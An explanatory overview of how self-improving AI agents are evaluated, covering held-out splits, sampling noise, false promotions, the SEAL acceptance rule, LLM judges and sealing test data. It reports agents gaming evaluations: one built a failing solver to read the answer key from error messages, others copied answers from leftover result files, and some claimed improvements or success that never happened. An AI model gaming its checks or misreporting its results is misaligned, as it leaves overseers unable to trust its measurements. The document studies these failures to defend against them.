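# Sealed holdout sets, frozen graders and evaluation leakage in self-improving AI systems

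## What does a self-improvement loop look like, and what can go wrong in its tests?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own prompts, code, tools or training, tests each changed version, and builds on the versions that score well. Most such systems from 2025 and 2026 are agents. An agent consists of a large language model (LLM), which writes text and code, and software that lets the model open files and run commands. Much of an agent is ordinary text and code, so an agent that can program can also edit itself.

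In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such proofs impossible in practice and test rewrites on coding benchmarks instead. Unlike a proof, a good test score can result from luck or cheating, so the value of the procedure depends on how the developers run the test.

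### One round, step by step

For example, a coding agent that repairs bugs in software projects may edit its own prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every session) and its own tools (the small programs it calls to search, view and change files). Its developers keep 500 tasks hidden from it, each a bug with a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The current version, called the incumbent, solves 350 of them, or 70%.

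A round begins when an AI system, called the proposer, suggests a change. In this case the proposer is the agent itself. It reads the logs of its failures on practice tasks and finds that it often edits long files after viewing only the top. It writes a tool that shows a file by line range and adds a sentence about the tool to its prompt. The edited agent is called the candidate.

The candidate then attempts the 500 hidden tasks. A grader, here a script that runs each task's tests, scores its repairs. Suppose it solves 362 tasks, or 72.4%. An acceptance rule then determines which version to keep, based on the two scores. The simplest rule keeps whichever version scored higher, so the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Finally, the developers give the proposer some information about the outcome, which shapes its next idea. They might return one word, "accepted" or "rejected", or the score,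 or the full log of every task.

Leaving out the acceptance rule measurably harms performance. *Scale and Selection* (2026) describes experiments in which an LLM repeatedly edited the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) of a robot agent for kitchen tasks. When every edit became the base for the next, success on the training cases rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, then fell to 34% by round 8 and was 38% in round 10. Other runs kept an edit only if it scored higher than the current champion, which 22 of 30 challengers failed to do. The final champion solved 67% of held-out tasks, compared with 51% for the original harness. Individual decisions were much less reliable than this overall gain suggests, since the harnesses that the rule promoted averaged 54.0% on the held-out tasks and those it rejected averaged 50.9%.

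### What real loops change

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define a modification as any change to a system's prompt, code, tools, training procedure or parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Three systems from 2025 come up throughout the literature.

- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a coding agent around an LLM with frozen weights, and its best version solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software repositories, where the first version solved 20.0%.
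- Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe SICA, in which the best version so far edits the agent's own code, prompts and tools to produce the next version.
- Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs rewrite marked blocks of a program and an evaluation function supplied by the user scores each result.

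AlphaEvolve can also work on training recipes. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a file that trains an image classifier, with the network and optimizer inside the marked blocks and the evaluation function outside them. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a case closer to self-improvement. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, and the system found a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication used in Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

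Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a smaller loop of the same sort. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog overview, reports that autoresearch edits one training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if a single validation metric improves, and that it kept about 20 of roughly 700 attempts. The same overview describes SIA, a system that chooses as it runs whether to rewrite its harness or update the model's weights.

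Some of these systems keep an archive of versions instead of replacing one incumbent with one winner. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every variant that runs and can still edit code, and the variants' scores affect which ones get descendants. Zhang and colleagues defend the archive by pointing out that the ancestors of their best agent include two versions that scored below their parents. A rule that rejected any version scoring below its parent would have discarded both. SICA also keeps an archive but always builds on the version with the highest utility, which is weighted half on benchmark score and a quarter each on cost and running time. In both designs, a misleading score still affects which versions the system builds on.

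How much feedback the systems get varies just as much. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain earlier programs with their scores, and each parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads its own benchmark logs before it proposes a change. Sun and colleagues' own method returns only the promotion decision from the evaluation set.

### Why one set of examples is not enough

A loop of this kind needs three separate sets of examples because it uses examples for three purposes, and using an example for one purpose makes it unfit for the others. The first is a development set, which the proposer may read, run and fit as closely as it likes. In the running example, this set is the practice tasks. A high score on them proves little, since the agent could write a tool that handles only those bugs.

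The loop therefore needs an acceptance set, the 500 hidden tasks, for deciding whether to keep or reject each candidate. The proposer learns only what the agreed feedback contains about these tasks. Scores on the acceptance set can't reliably show how much the agent has improved, because the loop chose the winning version for scoring well on those tasks, and part of a winning score is usually luck. To measure the improvement, the developers need a final audit set that they use for nothing else. If they compare two finished agents' audit scores and ship the better one, they have used the audit set as another acceptance set.

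The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much a final measurement can change the estimate of a system's improvement. On the 50 tasks that guided its search on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The improvement was real, but about a third smaller than on the search tasks.

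Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies searched for better harnesses and reported results on the same benchmark. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final measurement. Averaged over three models, the score on the 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This is good evidence against large gains that carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence against small gains, because each of the 10 tasks used to choose the harness shifts the score by ten percentage points, and a test of 34 tasks could easily miss a true gain of a few points.

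Papers do not agree on what to call the three sets, and a reader has to check the role behind each name.

| Set | What it may serve for | Name in Sun and colleagues | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | Finding and fitting changes | Development data | Training tasks |
| Acceptance set | Keeping or rejecting candidates | Evaluation set | Validation tasks |
| Final audit set | Measuring the finished result | Held-out set | Test tasks |

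"Validation" usually means the acceptance role, as in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), where validation scores determine which harness to deploy and the search never has access to the test portion of a puzzle game. The term "audit" is more likely to mislead. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) rewards an agent during its run for lowering its prediction error on a "sealed audit". Because that set steers the agent, it is closest to an acceptance set, and a final audit would need other examples.

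The meaning of a guarantee also depends on how the evaluation set was used. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) guarantees a final agent no worse than the best snapshot from the search. This applies to scores on the validation set, which was used to choose among the snapshots, and the snapshots may rank differently on new tasks.

### Leaked tasks and compromised graders

If the 500 hidden tasks sit in a folder that the coding agent can read, the agent could find them, copy the repairs into a new tool and score 95% without getting any better at fixing new bugs. This is an example of leakage, in which the proposer gets information about the acceptance set beyond the feedback that the developers meant to give. Information can also leak through error messages. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case from the Meta-Agent Challenge benchmark in which an agent built a solver designed to fail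 so that the error messages would contain the answer key, then read the messages.

The proposer can also copy answers from data it was allowed to read. In *HarnessEvolve*, a separate LLM checks each edited file for failed questions paired with their correct answers, and the system rejects the edit if the LLM's leakage score passes a threshold. This check suits plain copying, but a tool that encodes the same answers indirectly would be harder to detect.

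A grader can fail even if the tasks stay secret. The candidate's new tool might overwrite the test files, or end the test process early and report success. If the grader is an LLM, text in the candidate's output may sway its verdict. A proposer that writes its own tests controls part of the grader from the start. None of this has to be intentional. If the developers update a testing library between scoring the incumbent and scoring the candidate, the scores of 350 and 362 come from different tests, so the difference between them means little.

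### Luck without cheating

The remaining failure is sampling error, which can occur even without a leak or a faulty grader because the 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs that the agent will meet. Suppose the agent would repair exactly 70% of all such bugs. It might solve 343 tasks in one sample of 500 and 360 in another, because some samples contain more easy bugs and because an LLM does not act identically each time. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured score and the true rate. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points, when *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 500. Roughly two samples in three give a score within 2 points of the true rate, and 19 in 20 give one within 4. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 tasks.

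Comparing two versions on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because an easy sample helps both. Say the candidate solves 31 tasks that the incumbent missed and fails 19 that the incumbent solved, which accounts for its lead of 12. A candidate no better than the incumbent would do at least this well on those 50 tasks about 6% of the time. The new file-viewing tool may well help, but one comparison isn't enough to be sure.

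Published loops often use small test samples. Robeyns and colleagues scored SICA on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error is about 7 points, and the score went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive rounds. The agent changed between rounds, so the swing may not be entirely due to chance, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it is. Samples stay small because of cost. That run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in model calls.

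An unchanged agent's score can vary between runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks like the running example. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

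Suppose the coding agent's 500 tasks are perfectly sealed. The agent cannot read them, the grader is sound and never changes, and the agent learns only whether each candidate was accepted or rejected. It proposes ten candidates whose edits make no difference, such as a renamed tool or a reworded instruction. The grader runs the incumbent and the ten candidates afresh. All eleven versions are equally good, so, ties aside, each has a one in eleven chance of getting the top score. The simplest acceptance rule therefore has a ten in eleven chance of promoting an edit that did nothing.

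The winner will also look convincing. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten equally good candidates will score on average about 2.3 points above their true level, which is almost the lead that the file-viewing tool had. The loop has then made a false promotion, an accepted change that does not improve true performance, even though the seal kept every task secret.

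More rounds bring more chances for such accidents, even with fresh tasks each time. Reusing the same tasks adds another problem, because later candidates build on whatever happened to win on those tasks before. Acceptance scores can then drift increasingly far above true performance, which is called adaptive overfitting.

Sun and colleagues measured how often false promotions occur when the proposer has little room to cheat. In each of 200 rounds, an LLM proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings, and the simplest rule promoted the change with the largest gain on 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of that rule's promotions, nearly a fifth, brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. With 10,000 evaluation examples, there were still 71 such promotions. Some of these promotions may have brought tiny real gains, since even 50,000 examples leave some measurement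 error.

In that experiment, which used 2,000 evaluation examples, the classifiers ended 7.04 points better than they began, and the evaluation set overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. When a coding agent is judged on 50 or 500 tasks, the scores used for selection are far noisier.

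## Why not let the system test its own changes?

An acceptance set takes time to build and money to run, while a coding agent can write its own tests in minutes. In the running example, the agent that wrote the file-viewing tool could write twenty tests for it and keep the tool if they all pass, so nobody would have to collect 500 hidden tasks.

This plan is weak because the tool and its tests come from the same understanding of the problem. If the agent wrongly assumes that no file is longer than 10,000 lines, it may write a tool that breaks on longer files and tests that never try one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that self-written tests can share the candidate's assumptions and errors.

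### Perfect self-scores, poor play

The most direct measurements come from the July 2026 experiments that introduced SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), a procedure for accepting changes. Each run starts with a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a file of tests for that program. For ten rounds, an LLM agent edits both files. The agent sees a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests that pass. After the last round, the program plays 30 hidden games, which serve as a final audit set. These games respond slightly differently from what the agent expects. For example, a game may repeat the previous action instead of obeying the new one.

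The verifier-deployment gap is the difference between the score a system gives itself and its result on the hidden games. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gave itself full marks in all five games the developers tried.

| Game | GPT-5.5's self-score | Hidden games | Random play | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
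| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

A Pong score of −21 means that the program lost every point. Self-scores run from 0 to 1 and game scores do not, so the size of the gap between them depends on how the game scores are scaled. Dividing by 19.1, the best average that any model reached on Breakout without protection, turns GPT-5.5's score of 7.4 into 0.39, which is 0.61 below its self-score. If the human reference is used instead, the gap is 0.76.

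The other models also gave themselves high scores, although some had smaller gaps between their self-scores and their hidden-game scores. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, gave itself a lower score than GPT-5.5 gave itself in every game, and scored higher in the hidden games. All 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the finished program scored below random play.

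An agent can pass its own tests and still play badly without cheating. In some runs, the agent never finds a good way to play, but its tests are easy enough to pass anyway. In others, it finds one and then loses it in a later edit. In one unprotected Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the share of self-written tests that passed stayed near 100%.

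Some of the gap may come from the altered game dynamics, because an agent could write fair tests of the ordinary game and still fail on hidden games that work differently. The comparison is still reasonable, since real deployment often differs from practice too. But the gap could be smaller for an agent that can test under the conditions it will face.

### A limit that better tests may not remove

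A more skilled agent may be able to close the gap by writing better tests, depending on how much good and bad changes differ in what the agent can observe.

Suppose a candidate either improves true performance (the good case) or doesn't (the bad case). Each case has its own probability distribution over the evidence the agent might see, such as test results and logs. The total variation distance *D* between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if every observation is equally likely in both cases and 1 if no observation can occur in both.

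Any way of deciding amounts to choosing a set *A* of observations that lead to acceptance. The false acceptance rate is then the probability of *A* in the bad case, P<sub>bad</sub>(*A*), and the false rejection rate is 1 − P<sub>good</sub>(*A*). Adding them gives

false rejections + false acceptances = 1 − [P<sub>good</sub>(*A*) − P<sub>bad</sub>(*A*)] ≥ 1 − *D*,

because the difference in brackets can't exceed *D*.

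Suppose the file-viewing tool passes all twenty of its tests 90% of the time if it helps and 70% of the time if it doesn't. If the agent sees only whether all the tests passed, *D* is 0.2. An agent that keeps a tool only when every test passes will reject 10% of good tools and accept 70% of bad ones, so its two error rates add up to 0.8. If it accepts everything, they add up to 1. No other rule based on the same evidence can bring the sum below 0.8.

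More tests help only if they provide new evidence. Ten independent batches of tests with the same odds would raise *D* to about 0.59 and lower the floor to 0.41. But batches that an agent writes from one mistaken assumption aren't independent. If none of them opens a long file, a thousand batches can provide no more evidence about long files than one.

The inequality doesn't show that *D* is small in any actual task, and the Atari scores don't measure *D*. An outside examiner with the same evidence faces the same floor, so the limit isn't specific to self-written tests. An agent whose tests closely reproduce deployment could have a *D* near 1, and the inequality would then hardly constrain it. Even then, the agent might not use the evidence well.

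### SEAL's acceptance rule

SEAL lets the agent keep its own tests but takes the final decision away from them. Four conditions define it:

- The developers supply the acceptance set, and the agent cannot alter it.
- The agent cannot read the set, which requires technical isolation.
- After each comparison the agent learns one bit, accept or reject, so that it has no score to optimise.
- If a candidate does clearly worse than the incumbent, SEAL restores the whole incumbent.

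Under the last condition, a non-regression rule, SEAL accepts a candidate if its score on the acceptance set is no more than a small tolerance below the incumbent's. Without the tolerance, the rule would reject about half of all candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, because of noise. But small losses can add up, because each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent. With a tolerance of one point, the system could lose ten measured points over ten rounds without a rejection.

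The developers compared SEAL against a system with no protection and against three rules that rely on the agent's own evidence. The "monotone" rule forbids visible weakening of the tests. The "discriminative" rule requires the candidate to beat a trivial baseline. The third rule, the endogenous gate, can return to the incumbent, as SEAL does, but has no outside acceptance set. A final variant differs from SEAL only in that the agent also sees its acceptance scores after a rejection. The table gives hidden-game scores on Breakout, averaged over three runs. The figure after the ± sign is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

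| Model | No protection | Monotone | Discriminative | Endogenous gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
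| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The monotone and discriminative rules both did worse than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations, and a candidate can beat a trivial baseline and still play worse than the version it replaces.

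SEAL had a higher average than no protection for all six models, which would happen about once in 64 tries if SEAL made no difference. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each cell had only three random seeds and the ranges are wide. The averages and half-ranges imply that Gemini's worst SEAL run beat its best unprotected run. But for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao, the best unprotected run beat the worst SEAL run. Doubao's best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart, and the worst must have scored below 18, which is lower than Doubao's unprotected average.

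The evidence for hiding the scores is weaker still. Revealing them made no difference for DeepSeek, whose average and half-range were the same in both columns. For Gemini, MiniMax and Kimi, SEAL's lead over the revealed variant was between 2.0 and 3.4 points, well within the spread of the runs. Only Doubao and GPT-5.5 did much worse with the scores revealed, and Doubao's results also had the widest range in the table. But hiding the scores didn't lower any model's average.

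The conditions in this table did not all get the same number of proposals, so extra search could explain part of SEAL's advantage. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, four models averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 with the endogenous gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The average drop from a run's peak to its final version was 6.9 points without protection, 0.5 with the endogenous gate and 0.4 with SEAL. Most of the benefit here came from being able to revert to an earlier version, and the outside acceptance set added only 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 with the endogenous gate in this comparison but 7.2 in the larger table, so the value of that gate remains unclear.

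SEAL also did better than no protection in nine of 12 comparisons on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. It tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties involved Pong programs that lost every point with or without SEAL, so the acceptance rule had no good version to preserve.

SEAL can still make false promotions. In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, it accepted two early versions and rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted version raised the acceptance score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden-game score from 17.6 to 13.8.

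### Would an independent judge be enough?

Atari agents wrote their own tests, so giving the decision to a separate, stronger model might fix the problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edits a website's signup pages. A simulator calculates how many users would sign up, based on the page's size, text length, number of signup steps and whether it has a clear call to action. The simulator runs where the agent cannot reach it, and every run starts with a check that the agent cannot read a secret string stored beside the simulator.

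Park and Choi kept the agent and task fixed and varied only the evaluator that decides whether to deploy each edit. The first evaluator relies on the agent's own report. The second is a stronger LLM that reads the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to demand evidence and reject by default. The third accepts an edit only if simulated signups rise. They call it out-of-band because its information comes from outside the agent's transcript and files. They tested each evaluator in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles across the three evaluators.

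The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. With the self-report evaluator, which accepted every change, signups rose from 33.3 to an average peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7 as the agent added plausible but harmful touches such as customer testimonials. The runs with the LLM judge ended at 86.7 and the out-of-band runs at 113.0.

The judge was more critical than the agent, but it accepted 4 of the 10 edits that brought no gain and rejected 3 of the 8 that helped. One edit it accepted, a new banner with a list of benefits, reduced signups by 23. The judge's two error rates add up to 0.775, close to the minimum of 0.8 in the file-viewing tool example. If those rates are typical, the *D* of the judge's evidence was at least 0.225, but 18 edits are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

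Park and Choi ran a second task in which success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. The self-report evaluator still accepted everything, and half of what it accepted brought no gain. So a strong judge can be enough when the evidence of success is in the files and the judge checks them.

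A judge may also rely on the wrong evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when the system's state shows they failed. LLM judges tended to treat the agent's confident closing message as proof of completion. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write no such message, the judges scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There, they tended to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

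Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the out-of-band evaluator had accepted its edit, without the signup numbers. The runs ended at an average of 110.0 instead of 113.0, and the ranges overlapped. As with most of the models in the SEAL experiments, the decision to keep or reject an edit seems to have mattered more than the numbers behind it.

Several features of this pilot favour the out-of-band evaluator. Its rule is to reject any edit that lowers signups, so its perfect record on that count was guaranteed by design. The simulator applies the same random numbers to every version within a run, which removes the noise that would cause errors with real users. Signups are also a narrow goal. When the agent removed the email verification step, signups rose by 7 and the simulator counted a gain. The LLM judge rejected the edit because it would bring in unverified signups, and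 a real company might well consider that rejection the better decision.

### What self-written tests are good for

An agent's own tests can help it find mistakes even when they aren't used to decide whether its changes are accepted, and agents often test too little. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, analyzes failed attempts on the seven tasks where development-set scores were the worst predictors of hidden performance. In five of them, the main failure was that the agent did not test its work on cases like the hidden ones. One agent had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured the speedup only on those programs.

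Even poor tests can help guide a system's work. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to guide its repairs of software issues. On average, between 23% and 46% of these tests were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed once the official fix was in place. The tests still improved the repairs. Using them to decide which repairs to accept would be dangerous, because a faulty test may reject a good repair or approve a bad one.

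How an agent uses its tests also matters. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), models wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then revised their programs. GPT-4o predicted the right output for about 90% of its tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but got every output right on only 59% of the problems. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the details of its failed tests, it revised programs that had been correct, and its success rate fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. In another version of the experiment, the models saw the values of variables as the program ran, but not whether it passed the tests. GPT-4o's success rate then rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on a second set of problems. These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably write better tests, but the reason for the difference should still hold, since an expected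 output can be wrong while a recorded value is a fact about the program.

Newer agents use many of their tests to look at values. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The test files contained about five times as many statements that print a value as assertions, which check a condition. Agents that wrote test files more often did not necessarily solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 created them on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When discouraged from writing test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text that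 a model reads). It also solved 13 fewer tasks, so the files may have helped a little.

A self-improving system can also improve its own evaluators if the ones it trusts are chosen by a check outside them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved a coding agent and an LLM code reviewer together, using the reviewer's grades to help guide the search. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The benchmark's own tests were still used to check the agent's code, and a new reviewer could replace the old one only if it was better at judging patches with known accept or reject decisions.

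## How is the acceptance set kept out of the proposer's reach?

One of SEAL's conditions is that the agent cannot read the acceptance set. Putting the tasks in a hidden folder isn't enough, because every candidate has to attempt them, and most candidates are agents that can open files and run commands. A full seal takes six steps:

1. Draw the split between development and acceptance tasks, and fix it before the first proposal.
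2. Remove acceptance tasks that are near-duplicates of development tasks.
3. Store the acceptance set where the proposer has no credentials, meaning no account, password or key that opens it.
4. Receive each candidate as an artefact, a finished file or set of files such as a patch, a prompt or a model's weights.
5. Score the artefact in a separate environment and delete that environment afterwards.
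6. Return only the feedback that the developers agreed on in advance.

### Drawing the split

A proposer that can influence which tasks count can raise its score without improving. The incumbent in the running example solves 350 of the 500 hidden tasks, so dropping 50 of the tasks it fails would raise its score from 70% to 77.8%. Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, warn that this kind of tampering is hard to notice because the results look like those of a successful run.

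Huang and colleagues' system improves an agent's skills, which are folders of written instructions that the agent opens when a task calls for them. One AI agent, the benchmark adaptor, turns the user's description of a benchmark into a list that assigns every task to training, validation or test. A different agent, the evolver, starts writing skills only after the system has frozen this list. The adaptor also fills a folder with material that the evolver may read. Because the adaptor sees all the data, it could put hidden tasks in that folder by mistake, so the researchers checked the folder by hand.

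A fixed list doesn't help much if nearly the same task appears on both sides of the split. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a music classifier trained and tested on pairs of live performances. No pair was in both the training and the held-out data, but a single performance could appear in both as part of different pairs. Meiklejohn concluded that all recordings of a performance must stay on the same side. For stronger claims, whole shows must stay together, because songs from one night share a venue, crowd and sound mix. Comparing files byte by byte doesn't find these overlaps, since two recordings of one performance can differ in every byte.

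Coding tasks have the same problem when a project fixes one bug separately in two versions of its software. Suppose 50 of the 500 hidden tasks have a near-copy among the practice tasks, and the incumbent solves 35 of those 50. A candidate that has stored the practice repairs might solve all 50, which would add 3 points to its score, more than the 2.4 points by which the file-viewing tool beat the incumbent.

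Huang and colleagues split SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of work on Excel files, into 57 training, 57 validation and 104 held-out tasks. As many as ten tasks share one reference workbook, so the researchers kept these related tasks in the same set. In one run, two rounds of new skills raised the number of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts from 10 to 36 on the training set, but only from 5 to 10 on the validation set. Much of what the evolver learned, with access to the training answers, evidently applied only to the training tasks. If related tasks had been in both sets, some of that learning would probably have counted as progress on validation. An agent also tends to solve or fail related tasks together, so a set of 57 may provide less evidence than 57 unrelated tasks would.

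Anything developers compute from hidden tasks should also be sealed. If they tune a threshold on held-out results, the threshold contains information about those results. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after two failures, one of which was leakage. An earlier integrity check had found that two stored values matched, but both came from the same contaminated computation.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) automates part of the search for such traces. In the study, an agent improves a program over 15 sessions. Before the first session, three scripts scan the agent's starting files for identifiers of held-out tasks, names of winning methods, tuned parameter values and high-precision numbers from answer keys. The scripts also look for text or code from which the agent could reconstruct the held-out split. For example,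 in one task the agent practises packing odd numbers of circles into a square and the held-out test uses even numbers, so a single sentence could reveal the whole test. The scripts can find only what their writers thought to look for, and they don't cover files the agent later creates or downloads.

### Handing over and scoring a candidate

Liang and colleagues keep the held-out tasks outside their agent's workspace and tell the agent not to read anything outside it. Developers need a barrier that works even if the proposer ignores such instructions, so a stronger design has the operating system refuse any attempt to read those files.

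Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe such a design from Anthropic's fellowship program in August 2026. Their proposers are AI agents that invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small open-weight models. Each agent trains a model for about 30 minutes and submits the weights to a separate evaluator, which runs the tests and returns scores. The held-out data belongs to a user account that only the evaluator can read. The agent's processes run under another account, which has no permission to open the data.

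Submitting an artefact keeps the proposer's session, with its memory, open connections and credentials, out of the scoring environment. The developers can also inspect the artefact before it is scored. In the design by Chen and colleagues, another AI model reads the training code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data. Its approval covers only that exact code, so an edited method needs a new approval before the evaluator will score it.

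In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a simpler check in PROCTOR, a system that rewrites prompts for contract-review agents. A script scans each proposed change for text that tells the agent to read files, browse the web or run commands. It rejected three changes in about fifty rounds. Wahi acknowledges that it would miss a harmful instruction worded in an unfamiliar way.

The evaluator then runs the candidate in a new environment, typically a container, which keeps a program's files and processes apart from the rest of the computer. In Wahi's early experiments, agents worked in reused folders where result files from previous evaluations still contained the expected answers. The agents found the answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tasks. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agents' file tools, the score was 68.1%. Across six sets of tasks, the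 runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Some of that drop may have come from losing the tools, since a few agents got stuck trying to use the missing tools. But six perfect scores and the agents' own records leave little doubt that they copied answers.

### Why the candidate needs confinement too

The proposer never has to see the hidden tasks, but the candidate does, because it can't repair a bug without reading its description. The candidate may also be the proposer's next version. If it saves the bug descriptions in a shared folder or a memory file, the next proposer can read them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since many agents are designed to save notes about their work. Deleting the environment after scoring removes the notes if the candidate couldn't write anywhere else.

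The answers should also stay out of the environment where the candidate works. In EvoSkill v2, the agent attempts each task in its own container, and the grader later scores a snapshot of the agent's working folder. The coding agent in the running example could likewise receive the repository and the bug report and return a patch without entering the container that holds the tests. Code from the patch would still run next to those tests, so the grader also needs protection.

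An agent with network access can leak hidden inputs as well as look up answers. Anthropic notes in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* that some shopping sites automatically create lasting public pages from search queries, so an agent that searches for the text of a hidden question may publish it. Huang and colleagues turned off web search and blocked every network address except the API through which the agent calls its LLM. If another company runs that API, it receives the hidden inputs, and keeping them sealed depends partly on how that company handles them.

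### Four designs compared

In the table, "hidden results" means scores on tasks that the proposer cannot see.

| Design | What keeps the tasks hidden | What the proposer learns from hidden results | How the system uses hidden results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The evolver's machine receives only training material | Nothing | To track progress and measure the final skills |
| Wahi | The models that draft changes have no tools and see only training cases | Nothing | To warn of overfitting |
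| Liang and colleagues | The tasks are outside the workspace | Nothing | To measure each saved version after the run |
| Chen and colleagues | Only the evaluator's account can read the held-out data | Scores on each benchmark it is trying to improve | To rank methods and guide further proposals |

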